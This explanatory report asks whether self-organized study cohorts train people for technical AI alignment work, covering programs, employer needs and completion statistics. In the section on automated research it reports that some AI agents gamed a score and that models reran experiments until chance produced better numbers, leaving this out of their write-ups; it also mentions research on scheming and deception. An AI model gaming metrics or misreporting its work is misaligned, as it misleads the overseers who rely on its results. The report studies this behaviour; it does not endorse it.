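# Do self-organized study cohorts produce people capable of technical alignment work?

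## Study cohorts and the routes into alignment work

Technical AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, and to find out when they do not. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, describes the goal as training models to be helpful and honest, since a powerful model that tried to manipulate or deceive people could do great harm. Newcomers often prepare for the field in a study cohort, a group that works through the same material on the same schedule and meets regularly. Some cohorts have paid staff and hard entrance tests. In a self-organized cohort, members or volunteers run everything, with no paid teacher and little or no selection. Such groups cost very little to start, so it matters a good deal whether their members become able to do the research or only read about it.

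### What the work looks like

Much of technical alignment work is programming. A researcher might build an evaluation, a set of test questions or staged situations that measures how often a model does something unwanted, then run it on several models and read the transcripts to check that the score reflects that behavior.

Other researchers look inside the model. A common training exercise uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 tends to continue with "Mary". The researcher copies internal signals, piece by piece, from a run on one sentence into a run on a different sentence and checks which copies change the answer. Those pieces make up the "circuit" for that task.

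A third job is to deliberately train a model to misbehave in a known way and see whether a detection method catches it. MATS, a research program for people entering the field, lists projects of this kind in *Autumn 2026*, on scheming, where a model pursues aims it hides from its overseers. Some alignment researchers write almost no code. One mentor in MATS's *Summer 2026* works on the theory of when humans can justifiably trust an AI system, and rates applicants by "philosophical skill times mathematical skill".

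AI agents now do part of this work too, so the job is changing while people train for it. The AI company Anthropic had agents search for training methods that reduce failures such as deception. The best method for reducing deception also worked on a model four and a half times larger, and it outperformed the ideas of experienced researchers.

### Five kinds of training

The routes into the field differ mostly in how much of the organizing somebody else does. Three of the five can use the same exercises, which makes them easier to compare. The exercises come from the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a short course in London. ARENA says it posts its coding notebooks online for anyone to use because far more people apply than it has places for.

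Solo study needs only the notebooks and free time. *ARENA learning experience*, a learner's log from 2023, records 42.7 hours: 8.7 on the basics of neural networks, 8 on the inner workings of language models, 16 on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and 10 on training at scale. With nobody to object, the learner skipped one exercise as too advanced and parts of several others, including some of the material on model internals, which was difficult. *August 2025 review* (2025) describes another learner's first month of study. This learner drew up a roadmap from blog posts and career advice, spent some days on theory, and then started the ARENA notebooks.

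The study groups at the Recurse Center, a free retreat for programmers in New York, are an example of self-organized cohorts. Recurse Center's *About RC* describes full-time stays of six or twelve weeks with no teachers or curriculum, so participants who want to learn something together have to arrange it themselves. One participant's note, *ARENA*, describes joining a group there to cover the London material. Another participant's *ARENA Tech tips* (zachlipp, 2024) contains set-up notes for such a group and compares three ways of running the code, with beginners in mind. In London, a teaching assistant would deal with such set-up problems.

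Study groups at the Recurse Center are less open than they look, because the retreat screens its applicants. *Applying to RC* lists a written application, a 25-minute conversation and an interview in which the applicant writes code with a former participant, so everyone in the study group can already program. Open calls on the internet don't have this requirement. For one such call, *Starting AI Safety Study Group to do ARENA Curriculum*, applicants fill out a five-minute form about their availability and experience. The group offers accountability and people to ask questions.

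The website *ARENA in 12 weeks* gave part-time groups a timetable in 2026. Members read an explainer during the week, then met in fixed groups of two or three to work through a notebook. Under the rules in *How the course works*, the group shares one screen, members take turns at the keyboard, and anyone stuck may read the solution if they then work it out again in their own words. A later version of *ARENA in 12 weeks* drops the groups and lets learners start at any time and go at their own pace.

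Volunteers also run reading groups, which involve no coding. The *AI Safety Evals Reading Group* has met online most weeks since April 2025. Anyone can sign up, and a member presents a paper at each meeting. More than a dozen times, the presenter was one of the paper's authors. An older group had met 327 times as of *AISafety.com Reading Group Session 327*. Its host summarizes the week's article for half an hour before the discussion. Neither group has an end point at which members finish.

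In a facilitated cohort, an organization recruits the members, sets the timetable and supplies a discussion leader, who need not be a researcher. The biggest provider in this field is BlueDot Impact, a philanthropically funded start-up that has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 across courses on AI and biosecurity. Its *Technical AI Safety* course is free, but people must apply. For each unit, participants do two to three hours of reading and writing, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call. BlueDot promises an AI safety expert as discussion leader. The course teaches the main research areas and how the methods work, but participants do not build a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models).

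A taught bootcamp is a short, intensive and selective course with exercises and teaching assistants. At ARENA the day runs from ten to six, with about six hours of work, mostly pair programming after a morning lecture. After an optional week of basics, the course covers language model internals, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and ends with a small project. Applicants fill in a form, sit a coding test and have an interview. ARENA (2026) reports that 26 people finished its eighth round, which ran from late May to late June. Twelve of them held or were pursuing doctorates, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. The ninth round followed in October and November. In its call for applicants, ARENA (2026) offered travel, housing and food but no stipend.

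In a mentored research program, participants do research instead of exercises. At MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), each participant works on a project under one or more experienced researchers, many of them from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Research managers on the MATS staff meet most participants weekly and help when a project gets stuck. Participants who do well can apply for another six to twelve months of funded work. For its next summer round, MATS offers a $19,200 living stipend and $24,000 of computing. Admission takes months. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), which analyzes how MATS chose its summer 2026 group, describes a first screen graded by a language model, a second round of scoring, and a final stage in which mentors ranked the people they wanted.

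One example of each kind, with the figures that matter most:

| Kind | Example | Length and hours | Who gets in | Who helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo study | *ARENA learning experience* | 42.7 hours in all, at any pace | Anyone | Nobody |
| Self-organized cohort | *ARENA in 12 weeks* | 12 weeks; one 3–4 hour meeting a week, plus reading | Anyone who knows Python | One or two partners |
| Facilitated cohort | BlueDot Impact | 6 weeks at 5 hours, or 6 days at 5 hours | By application | A discussion leader |
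| Taught bootcamp | ARENA, eighth round | 5 weeks, full time | 30 to 35 offers from 571 applicants | Teaching assistants |
| Mentored research program | MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks at 40 hours | About 120 offers from 2,200 applicants (summer 2026) | A mentor for at least an hour a week; research managers |

ARENA gives two figures for its number of offers, 30 and 35. Either way, it accepted 5–6% of applicants, about the same share as MATS. The solo learner's 42.7 hours are a little over a third of the working time in ARENA's four taught weeks.

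*Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes TARA, a program that ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Its 21 participants spent fourteen full Saturdays working through ARENA's material in pairs, with one remote teaching assistant. TARA doesn't fit any row of the table because it had more staff than a study group and far fewer than the London course.

### How the reading group spread

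Much of this goes back to a discussion group in Cambridge, England, which in late 2020 was the city's only regular AI safety activity. People read a paper and met to discuss it. Newcomers lacked the background and tended not to come back, while those who knew the subject learned little from the others. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to write a curriculum that would take readers through the subject in order.

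The trial round, from January to March 2021, was for people who ran local groups elsewhere. Ngo and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, each led five of them through seven weeks of readings to prepare them to lead their own groups. That summer EA Cambridge, a local branch of the effective altruism movement, opened the program to everyone under the name AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The organizers expected around 50 applications and received more than 250. They took 168 participants and 28 discussion leaders, and sorted people into groups of about five with similar backgrounds. Each week the participants read for about two hours and talked for an hour and a half. After seven weeks they could spend about ten more hours on a project of their own. Organizers chose the members and offered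 training to the discussion leaders, so the program was a facilitated cohort from the start, although people often remember it as a reading group.

The curriculum was public, and the organizers offered their guides to anyone who wanted to run a local version. Others soon used the format with much less organization. In the summer of 2022, Ninell ran a group in Berkeley on the same readings. It accepted everyone interested, slightly more than 20 people, and two of its three discussion leaders were taking the course for the first time. Universities also adopted the format. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week version with teaching assistants and no homework. AI Safety Collab uses a different curriculum and centrally handles applications and scheduling for local groups of five to ten people in Europe and beyond.

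BlueDot Impact took over the original courses. The announcement for a Toronto group, *AI Governance High Energy Reading Group 8*, uses both the old name and BlueDot's for the same reading list. According to *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* (Landes, 2026), anyone may use BlueDot's materials to start a group without asking, provided they credit the source and give the course its own name. An official BlueDot cohort needs an experienced organizer, applicants must pass BlueDot's review, and BlueDot pays the discussion leader. A student who says they "did the BlueDot course" may therefore have studied with an expert and seven screened peers, or in a student society group with no screening.

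### Six claims in a row

Anyone who believes that a study cohort produces people capable of alignment work believes six things, each of which can fail separately.

1. People finish. The usual measure is the completion rate, the share of a stated starting group that meets a stated finishing requirement. A program can flatter itself through its choice of either.
2. They learn something. Feeling more confident after six weeks is a different thing from being able to do more.
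3. What they learn transfers to independent research. A notebook comes with a solutions file. In research, people have to choose a question, design and run a test of it, and judge the result without step-by-step direction.
4. They go on to do alignment work. Programs report this as a placement rate, the share of former participants doing a stated kind of work at a stated time.
5. The cohort made the difference. Some of its members would have got there anyway, and the counterfactual effect is what remains after subtracting them.
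6. It still works with many more people, when good discussion leaders and mentors are in short supply.

Suppose 100 people join a cohort, 50 finish, 20 can then run a small study of their own, and 8 find alignment jobs. If 6 of those 8 would have found the jobs anyway, the cohort added two researchers, although its organizers could truthfully advertise eight. People don't always go through these stages in order, since someone can drop out in week four and do good research later. But evidence for one of these outcomes is only weak evidence for the next, and a program can have excellent completion figures but no data on its participants' skills, their jobs, or whether the cohort made a difference.

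Most of the data come from the staffed and selective programs, which have the means and the contacts to survey their participants. ARENA surveyed all 26 of its summer participants before and after the course. MATS received 123 replies to a 2025 survey of its former participants, though *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that responding was voluntary and that successful alumni responded more often. Far fewer people pass through these programs than through the lighter ones. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* puts ARENA at about 75 people a year and MATS at more than 200, compared with the more than 10,000 people BlueDot has trained since 2022.

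Results from ARENA and MATS are also hard to apply to open study groups. Both programs reject about 94% of applicants after testing them, so some of what their participants later achieve reflects strengths they already had when they arrived.

The evidence on groups with no staff is mostly anecdotal. In Ninell's account of the Berkeley group, which is more candid than most, two or three members reported that the discussions had shaped their plans to some degree, five or six wanted to learn more before changing career, and two started projects. The group more or less died out after a weekend retreat. Landes asks organizers of independent groups to email BlueDot when they finish, giving the number of people who completed the course and the names of any standouts. These voluntary emails may be the closest thing to a central record of such groups.

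## What being capable of alignment work means

An organizer who emails BlueDot the names of a group's standouts may have little to judge by after eight weeks of discussion except how well people talk. Someone can talk well about alignment without being able to do any alignment work, so a better test is what the person can do unaided.

The strict standard is the ability to do independent research, which means choosing a question, designing and running a test, and judging the result. "Unaided" means that no other person steers the work, so AI tools are allowed. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed technical workers, whose median estimate was that such tools had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2. METR gives some reasons to doubt the size of that gain, but a test that banned the tools would still measure a way of working that people are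 moving away from. The standard also doesn't require programming, since a researcher who works on theory may test an idea with a proof or a counterexample.

### Four things people call "capable"

Suppose a study group wants to know whether a chatbot admits its mistakes less often when the user is angry. Priya has read widely and knows the field's arguments. She can explain that the question matters because a model that hides errors under social pressure may hide other things too. Tom has engineering skill. Once somebody tells him to write 500 prompts in a calm and an angry version, he has code running by the evening that sends them to the model and scores the answers. Only Lena shows independent research ability. She programs more slowly than Tom, but she notices that the angry prompts are also longer, adds some long calm ones, finds that most of the difference disappears, and decides that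 the question isn't worth another week.

Getting a job is a fourth thing, and it depends partly on the employer. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), an essay by a researcher then at the Alignment Research Center, lists reasons for rejection unrelated to the applicant, such as a lack of money or open positions. In one case, an employer rejected a very qualified candidate because of a clerical error and later hired them for the same job. A placement rate can therefore understate how many people became capable. It can also overstate the number, because a team may hire Tom and let someone else pick the questions.

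Reading groups mostly practice what Priya is good at, which has some value even by the strict standard. According to *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), a MATS report, the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it in conversation with a range of professionals. Those professionals have little time, so newcomers in a group usually have these conversations without them.

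### Two hard cases

Someone who has finished every ARENA exercise can program and knows the standard methods. If they still can't think of anything to test on their own, they are not yet capable by the strict standard. They may still become capable, because research ideas improve with practice, and almost everyone starts with poor ones, as *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* points out. However, exercises with known answers give very little of that practice.

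A strong engineer who needs a research lead is harder to classify. Employers value such people. In the comments on the 2024 MATS report, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that the team could not have produced *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a well-known paper, without research engineers. It would be odd to call those engineers incapable of alignment work. They can do part of it, and someone else has to do the rest. In the same discussion, one of the report's writers estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more hands-on hires. A cohort that produces good engineers is therefore useful if there are enough research leads for them to work with.

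### What employers say they want

MATS Research, which runs the MATS program, has interviewed people in the field about questions like this twice. Its 2024 report drew on 31 interviews. In the last quarter of 2025, it interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them in technical work and a few in governance. MATS chose the organizations itself and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, with no counts given for most statements. It also has a stake in the answer, since one of its conclusions is that programs like its own play a crucial role in hiring.

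Both reports sort researchers into three types:

- **Connectors** link theory to experiment and choose what to work on from their own picture of the problem. The 2024 report's examples include Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Evan Hubinger, who helped to lead the trial round of the Cambridge course.
- **Iterators** run experiments quickly, learn from each one and adjust. The main example is Ethan Perez of Anthropic.
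- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects and by explaining the work to others. MATS counts most of its own staff among them.

The types blur as people gain experience, and a person's type doesn't reliably indicate whether they can do independent research. An experienced iterator can, within a line of research that someone else may have started. A new iterator may work on a problem because a senior person called it useful, which makes them similar to an engineer who needs someone to lead them.

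In 2024 the safety teams at the big AI companies most wanted experienced iterators, to get through a backlog of experiments. Organizations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators, since most of them existed to pursue one connector's idea and had little use for a second connector. Organizations began to need amplifiers at around twenty staff. By late 2025 iterators were still the most wanted type, but a majority of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. Demand for amplifiers was also growing, and Ryan Kidd of MATS called them the low-hanging fruit of efforts to build the field on the podcast Into AI Safety.

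A commenter on the 2024 report objected that asking existing organizations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection seems right, because connectors often start new organizations, so a survey of employers will miss much of the need for them. One of the report's writers replied that they had deliberately said little about founders. The forecasts also need some caution, because the 2024 interviewees disagreed about future needs and MATS has not formally checked how well the report held up.

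### Too few people to supervise

According to the interviews of late 2025, a major bottleneck for technical organizations is a shortage of senior people who can supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality drops, and money doesn't quickly fix the shortage. Organizations respond by hiring only people who need very little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute at once. This has moved the entry requirement close to the strict standard, or above it. An engineer who needs a lead is useful in principle, but there may be no lead with time to supervise them.

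Supervision is one constraint, but internal headcount limits also kept some larger organizations from growing, even though their senior people had time to spare.

Because of the shortage, employers also rely above all on having worked with a candidate or on the word of someone they trust who has, since a bad hire uses up supervision they can't replace. Interviewees gave such references more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic letters count for little because, as one interviewee said, "every professor says their students are brilliant". This puts self-organized cohorts at a serious disadvantage, because even if members learn as much as they would in a mentored research program, no established researcher has watched them work.

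Watching people for longer helps only up to a point. Interviewees thought three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. Some wanted to observe people for longer, while others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many candidates. Another suggestion was for mentors to give each participant a structured evaluation of their research taste, speed, communication and independence. Interviewees described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. It means picking promising directions, keeping projects to a sensible size and setting priorities without constant guidance.

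### What AI agents leave for people to do

For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen of the research group Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers, who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Experiments in 2026 mostly support this, although agents are good at finding ideas when they can easily check whether an idea works.

The clearest case comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which a weak model trains a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans overseeing AI systems smarter than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each given a slightly different starting hint, then worked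 for five days, sharing findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

The best method carried over to new tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but it gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a full-sized commercial model. Some agents also gamed the score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so its method ignored the teacher and always chose that answer. Anthropic's staff caught and disqualified such entries. They had picked this research problem because it has a single objective score, and they note that most alignment problems don't.

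Anthropic draws two conclusions about human researchers. Many cheap attempts may make up for a lack of research taste, and the bottleneck may move from proposing ideas to checking them. Its later experiment on deception and other failures, reported in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, fits the first conclusion. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their methods, while Claude submitted more than 150 attempts in one run on deception. On average, Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score for deception, and the six humans who worked on that problem closed 20%. Much of that difference must come from the chance to try again. Claude's ideas were mostly familiar. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of its proposed methods used one published technique.

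*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI had models try to invent a new training method without internet access, using 3,000 hours on specialized chips. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that the models had never seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better number, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, newer models that probably had the human method in their training data, did not fully match it either.

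Both tasks had a numerical score, so that can't explain why agents did so much better in Anthropic's experiment than in Epoch's. A likelier reason is that Anthropic's agents had to beat a week of tuning by two people, while Epoch's had to match a published invention.

Agents do worst when nobody can give them a score. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The original researchers graded the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they failed because they were bad at judging what was good enough to publish, abandoning a wrong path, and responding imaginatively to flaws in the research design. A learner who has only done exercises has never had to do these things.

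*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress overall, but METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations, an everyday task for alignment researchers. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

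Agents have taken over much of running the test, but people still do most of the other three parts of independent research, which are choosing the question, designing the test and judging the result. This makes things harder for beginners. Interviewees in the MATS study said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools because they recognize badly designed code and send it back, while juniors often accept it. They expected demand for junior technical roles to shrink within two to five years. A cohort that only trains people to carry out specified experiments is therefore preparing them for jobs that employers expect to cut.

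Technical skill still matters. Somebody had to look closely at the agents' methods to discover that one of them always picked the most common answer, and interviewees still considered bootcamp-style training in machine learning important. But that training is worth less on its own than it used to be. In late 2026 Anthropic (2026) advertised paid research placements for professors, company founders and senior engineers, with no machine learning background required, at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. It said that the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing increasingly matters most. Anthropic plans to teach these people the technical material after they arrive, whereas most study cohorts start with that material and hope that judgment will follow.

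### How well anyone can judge a beginner

If judgment is the scarce skill, someone has to be able to recognize it in people who have barely started. An appendix to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* contains a rare attempt to measure how well this works. An anonymous senior researcher listed people they had met before 2021 and gave each two scores on a ten-point scale, one for how promising the person had seemed when they met and one for how promising they seemed at the time of scoring, often after an online search for what they had done since. For the 60 who had been junior and already motivated by AI safety, the average change was 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

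The average change shows that the researcher was neither too generous nor too harsh overall, but for any one person the spread matters more. If the changes follow a bell curve, about a third of people moved by more than 1.4 points, and one in seven by two points or more. Most scores lay between 5 and 8, so a typical error covers nearly half of that range. A junior who scored 6 would have about a two-in-three chance of ending up between 4.7 and 7.4, from the bottom of the usual range to near the top. If one junior scored 7 and another scored 6, and their scores change independently, there is about a 30% chance that the second now ranks above the first.

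The real figure is probably a little higher than 30%, because people's high first scores tended to fall and low ones tended to rise. The researcher initially considered the two people who now score highest "somewhat above average" and "below average".

These numbers come from one person, who guessed the early scores years later and warns against taking them too seriously. Knowing how people turned out would tend to pull the remembered scores toward the present ones, so the true spread may be wider. But some of the 60 really did get better or worse, which no first impression could have caught, so part of the spread isn't error. The early scores were also based on single meetings, and a mentor should learn more from ten weeks of working with someone.

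How much more is unclear. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, contributed her own history to the same essay. After an unsuccessful research internship, she concluded that she wasn't suited to technical research, and she thinks she probably scored below the usual admission threshold on a bootcamp's coding test. Stories like hers come from people who succeeded, so they show that early verdicts can be badly wrong but not how often. Her experience as a manager is more informative. She felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. How well people did seemed to depend heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them. She wrote that employers mostly want to know how fast someone will improve, which is harder to assess than what they can do now.

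Asking several people for their opinions would only partly fix this. If four judges make independent errors, averaging their scores halves the error, but it doesn't account for changes after they have given those scores. The organizer with a list of standouts usually has less experience than any of these judges, and would get better evidence from a piece of work that each member did alone than from an impression.

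## How many people finish

Members have to stay in a cohort long enough to produce work that someone could judge, so the first thing to check is whether they finish. Programs publish more figures on this than on anything else, and the reported rates range from about 1% to over 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in whom programs count as starting and what they require for finishing.

AIS Collab Germany, the German branch of AI Safety Collab, runs facilitated cohorts, mostly online, that meet once a week, with two to three hours of preparation. In winter 2023, 118 people applied and the organizers turned away almost nobody. Of the applicants, 63 came to at least one session and 30 completed the course, which is 25% of applicants and 48% of attendees. The first figure is more useful for deciding whether to pay for more advertising, and the second for estimating how many people at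 a first session will finish.

The definition of completion matters just as much. In summer 2024, 83 people applied, 60 attended and 38 completed, or 46% of applicants and 63% of attendees. Fewer than half of the attendees came to the last session, so members could evidently miss some sessions and still complete. Projects weren't required either, since the organizers received only two. Counting only people with a project would have lowered the rate to about 3% of attendees.

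Definitions can also change between rounds. AIS Collab Germany reports that 76% of accepted people became active participants in its much larger spring 2025 round, up from 73% in summer 2024. But in 2024 it counted people as active if they came to at least one session, and in 2025 it counted everyone with a place in a group, some of whom may never have attended. The three-point rise therefore doesn't show whether turnout changed.

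### Open online courses

A MOOC is an online course that anyone can join, usually at their own pace, with no fixed group and nobody who would notice an absence. Somebody working through ARENA's notebooks alone is in much the same position, so MOOC completion rates are the best available guide to how often solo learners finish. However, people who seek out ARENA's notebooks are probably more motivated than the average MOOC student.

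The figure people quote most often comes from Jordan, in *Massive open online course completion rates revisited*, who collected data on 221 courses. Completion ranged from 0.7% to 52.1% of the people who enrolled, with a median of 12.6%. A larger dataset covers every course that Harvard and MIT ran on the edX platform up to May 2018. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019), in *The MOOC Pivot*, analyzed 565 runs of these courses, with 12.67 million registrations. On average, 52% of the people who registered for a course never opened it. Their tables for the last year of the data, 2017–18, give four quite different rates for the same courses:

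| Starting group | Size | Finished | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | about 1.7 million | 30,650 | 1.8% |
| Opened the course | 980,589 | 30,650 | 3.1% |
| Stated in a survey that they intended to finish | 42,005 | 6,478 | 15.4% |
| Paid for a certificate | 46,326 | 21,321 | 46.0% |

Over the five years tabulated, 3–6% of the people who opened a course finished it, compared with 12–18% of those who intended to finish and 44–56% of those who paid. None of these rates showed a lasting improvement, despite years of investment in course design.

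People who paid for a certificate made up less than 5% of those who opened a course in 2017–18, but about 70% of those who finished. Among everyone else, 1% finished. Paying may help people persist, since quitting would waste the money. But people who are already determined to finish are also the most likely to pay, and these data don't distinguish between the two explanations. The same problem applies to deposits and stipends in alignment courses.

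Intending to finish seems to help, but about 85% of the people who intended to finish did not. *Uncovering MOOC completion* (Celik and Çağıltay, 2024) calculated completion in three ways for the same four courses. The rates were far higher for people who had intended to finish than for everyone enrolled or for active learners, but dropping out was common by all three measures.

Comparisons of completion rates that use different starting groups are easy to find. The online learning company Alison (2025) announced that 44% of the learners who started one of its courses in November 2025 completed it, and compared this with Jordan's median of 12.6%. But Jordan's median is based on everyone who enrolled, including those who never looked at the course.

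*Understanding MOOC Stopout Patterns* (Dai, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) examines when people leave online courses, using 5.37 million enrollments in 90 University of Pennsylvania courses between 2015 and 2025. In the average course, 18.7% of everyone enrolled submitted the first graded test and nothing after it. On average, another 7.3% stopped after each later test, and the losses shrank steadily as the course went on. Courses whose first test had more questions lost more people at that point. This is a correlation across courses on very different subjects, but it might be a reason for a study group to keep its first week's exercises short.

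Cohorts also lose many people before the first session. In the German winter round, 47% of applicants never attended, close to the 52% of edX registrants who never opened their course. Signing up is free in both cases, and a study group can't help retain people who never attend.

Georgia Tech's online master's degree in computer science falls between a MOOC and an ordinary university course. It uses MOOC-style teaching, but students must apply, pay $540 per class and meet deadlines. It accepts 74% of applicants. *Meet Me in the Middle* (Joyner, 2022) reports that 68% of the 23,835 people who had ever joined had graduated or were still enrolled. That figure makes retention look better than it is because it includes recent arrivals who had hardly had time to leave. Among those who joined between 2014 and spring 2019, 37% to 45% of each intake had dropped out. Joyner argues that universities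 began to keep more of their students only when they also became more selective. If so, a low completion rate in an open course is partly a result of admitting everyone, and an open study group shouldn't expect the completion rate of a selective one.

### Studying with other people

A study cohort adds a timetable and other people to a MOOC. An easy way to imitate the timetable is to ask students to plan ahead, and Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, tested this in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020) reports 269,169 students. In a survey before the course, each student received one of five short exercises, or none, at random. According to Young (2020), in *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*, a planning exercise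 asked students when and how they would fit the coursework into their lives. Another exercise asked them to pick someone to hold them to account.

In an earlier trial with 60,000 students, planning exercises had raised completion by as much as 29% among committed students who were fluent in English. In the large trial, planning made students more active for only the first few weeks, and they were no more likely to finish. Average effects were about a tenth of what the researchers had expected from the smaller trials. The only exercise that raised completion was one in which students wrote about their personal values. It raised completion by almost 3% among students in less developed countries, and only in courses where those students had been finishing less often than others. Results from one or two keen cohorts may shrink in the same way when the program is repeated with many more.

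*Effects of Accountability Interventions on Environmental Educators' Engagement in MOOCs* (Li, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,259 people taking a six-week Cornell course, most of whom had paid for it. The researchers asked a third of the participants to find someone inside the course to check on their progress, asked another third to find someone outside it, and left the rest alone. About 40% of those told to look inside the course earned a certificate, compared with 45% of those told to look outside it and 44% of those left alone. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the final project.

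The trial tested telling people to find a study partner, and few people got one, so it doesn't show that having a partner is useless. Of the 421 people told to look for a partner within the course, 128 named a particular person. One had sent friend requests to fellow students, who didn't accept them. After the course, 19% of all participants said they had talked with someone else taking it. Introductions may not be enough either, since grouping volunteers in a Penn State MOOC by how they liked to communicate and introducing them to each other did not raise completion.

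People who sign up for a course with friends or colleagues do better. *Learn With Friends* (Brooks, Stalburg and colleagues, 2015) reports on a free University of Michigan course for health professionals who teach. Among survey respondents, 39.5% of the 243 who had signed up with friends or colleagues passed, against 28.7% of the 797 who had signed up alone. Some met as formal study groups and others watched the lectures together. However, only a fifth of the class answered the survey, and people whose colleagues are taking a course may have a stronger professional reason to finish it. In *For Best Results, Pair MOOCs With In-Person Support*, Goldberg and Ladd (2019) recommend meeting in person because 37% of the people who finished their entrepreneurship MOOC had met local entrepreneurs for the assignments. They give no matching figure for those who dropped out, so the 37% can't support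 the recommendation.

The closest thing in this literature to self-organized cohorts is the study groups in an earlier Cornell course on environmental education. Registered students volunteered to lead local, bilingual or special-interest groups, which anyone registered could join. The course staff trained the leaders online but did not pay them. *Small Groups in a Social Learning MOOC (slMOOC)* (Krasny, DuBois et al., 2018) reports that about 24% of the 3,306 people who registered earned one of the course's two certificates, compared with about 66% of the 304 who joined a group.

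The starting groups are different again, which probably exaggerates the apparently enormous effect. More than a thousand registrants never entered the course site, and among the 2,294 who did, the certificate rate was about 34%. Among the 1,257 who completed at least one assignment, it was about 62%, close to the rate in the study groups. Some group members never did an assignment either, so a like-for-like comparison would probably still favor the groups, but by a smaller margin. It would not show whether the groups kept people going or attracted those who would have kept going anyway.

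Certificate rates varied widely among the ten groups that Krasny and colleagues followed most closely, all of them outside the English-speaking world. Every member earned a certificate in Mexico City and 80% did in Tehran, but nobody did in the groups in Togo and Tanzania. The four groups that met twelve or more times had rates of at least 67%, and no other group got above 33%. Frequent meetings may keep people going, but a group that is losing its members also stops meeting. All 15 members of the Togo group came regularly to its nine meetings, so its completion rate would be 100% if measured by attendance. They earned no certificates because their internet connection was too slow for the lectures, and they discussed the readings instead.

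Volunteer leaders drop out too. Of the 72 that Cornell accepted, 30 did not lead a group to the end. A self-organized cohort may stop when its leader leaves, because it has no paid staff to step in. Some members also earned certificates without doing all the reading, because several groups divided up the readings and summarized them for each other.

### Alignment cohorts

The alignment field's own programs mostly report higher rates than MOOCs do. Few of them count in the same way.

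Machine Learning Safety Scholars was a taught online bootcamp for undergraduates that the Center for AI Safety ran in summer 2022. Students took courses in machine learning and safety, with graded assignments, weekly discussions and teaching assistants. They were offered a $4,500 stipend, or $500 less if they skipped the final project. Woodside, who managed the program, reports more than 450 applications and just over 100 places. Sixty-three students graduated and 41 dropped out, so about 61% finished. Students originally had to pass every assignment to graduate, but the organizers later allowed two to be missing because about six students probably wouldn't have graduated in time otherwise. Without that change, the rate would have been about 55%.

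Woodside's report is unusual in listing why people left. Some students gave more than one reason. Thirteen had personal, family or health problems, twelve wanted to spend the time on something else, and eight found the work harder or slower than expected. Eight had plagiarized. Four never submitted the first assignment or replied to messages, and three had work or school commitments. Two blamed confusing messages from staff, and six gave no reason.

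Time explains much of this. Applicants had to tick a box confirming that they could spend 30 to 40 hours a week on the course, but many thought this was an exaggeration. Each week's work wasn't due until a week after that week ended, so students put off starting, and several times most of the class was behind. At first the staff rarely gave extensions without a reason such as illness. Woodside suspects some students left because they expected to be refused an extension, and others copied answers because they felt cornered. The odds of dropping out were also 5.5 times higher for women than for men, though with so few students the estimate is very rough (80% interval 2.6 to 12). Woodside regrets not following up sooner with students who were falling behind, especially women.

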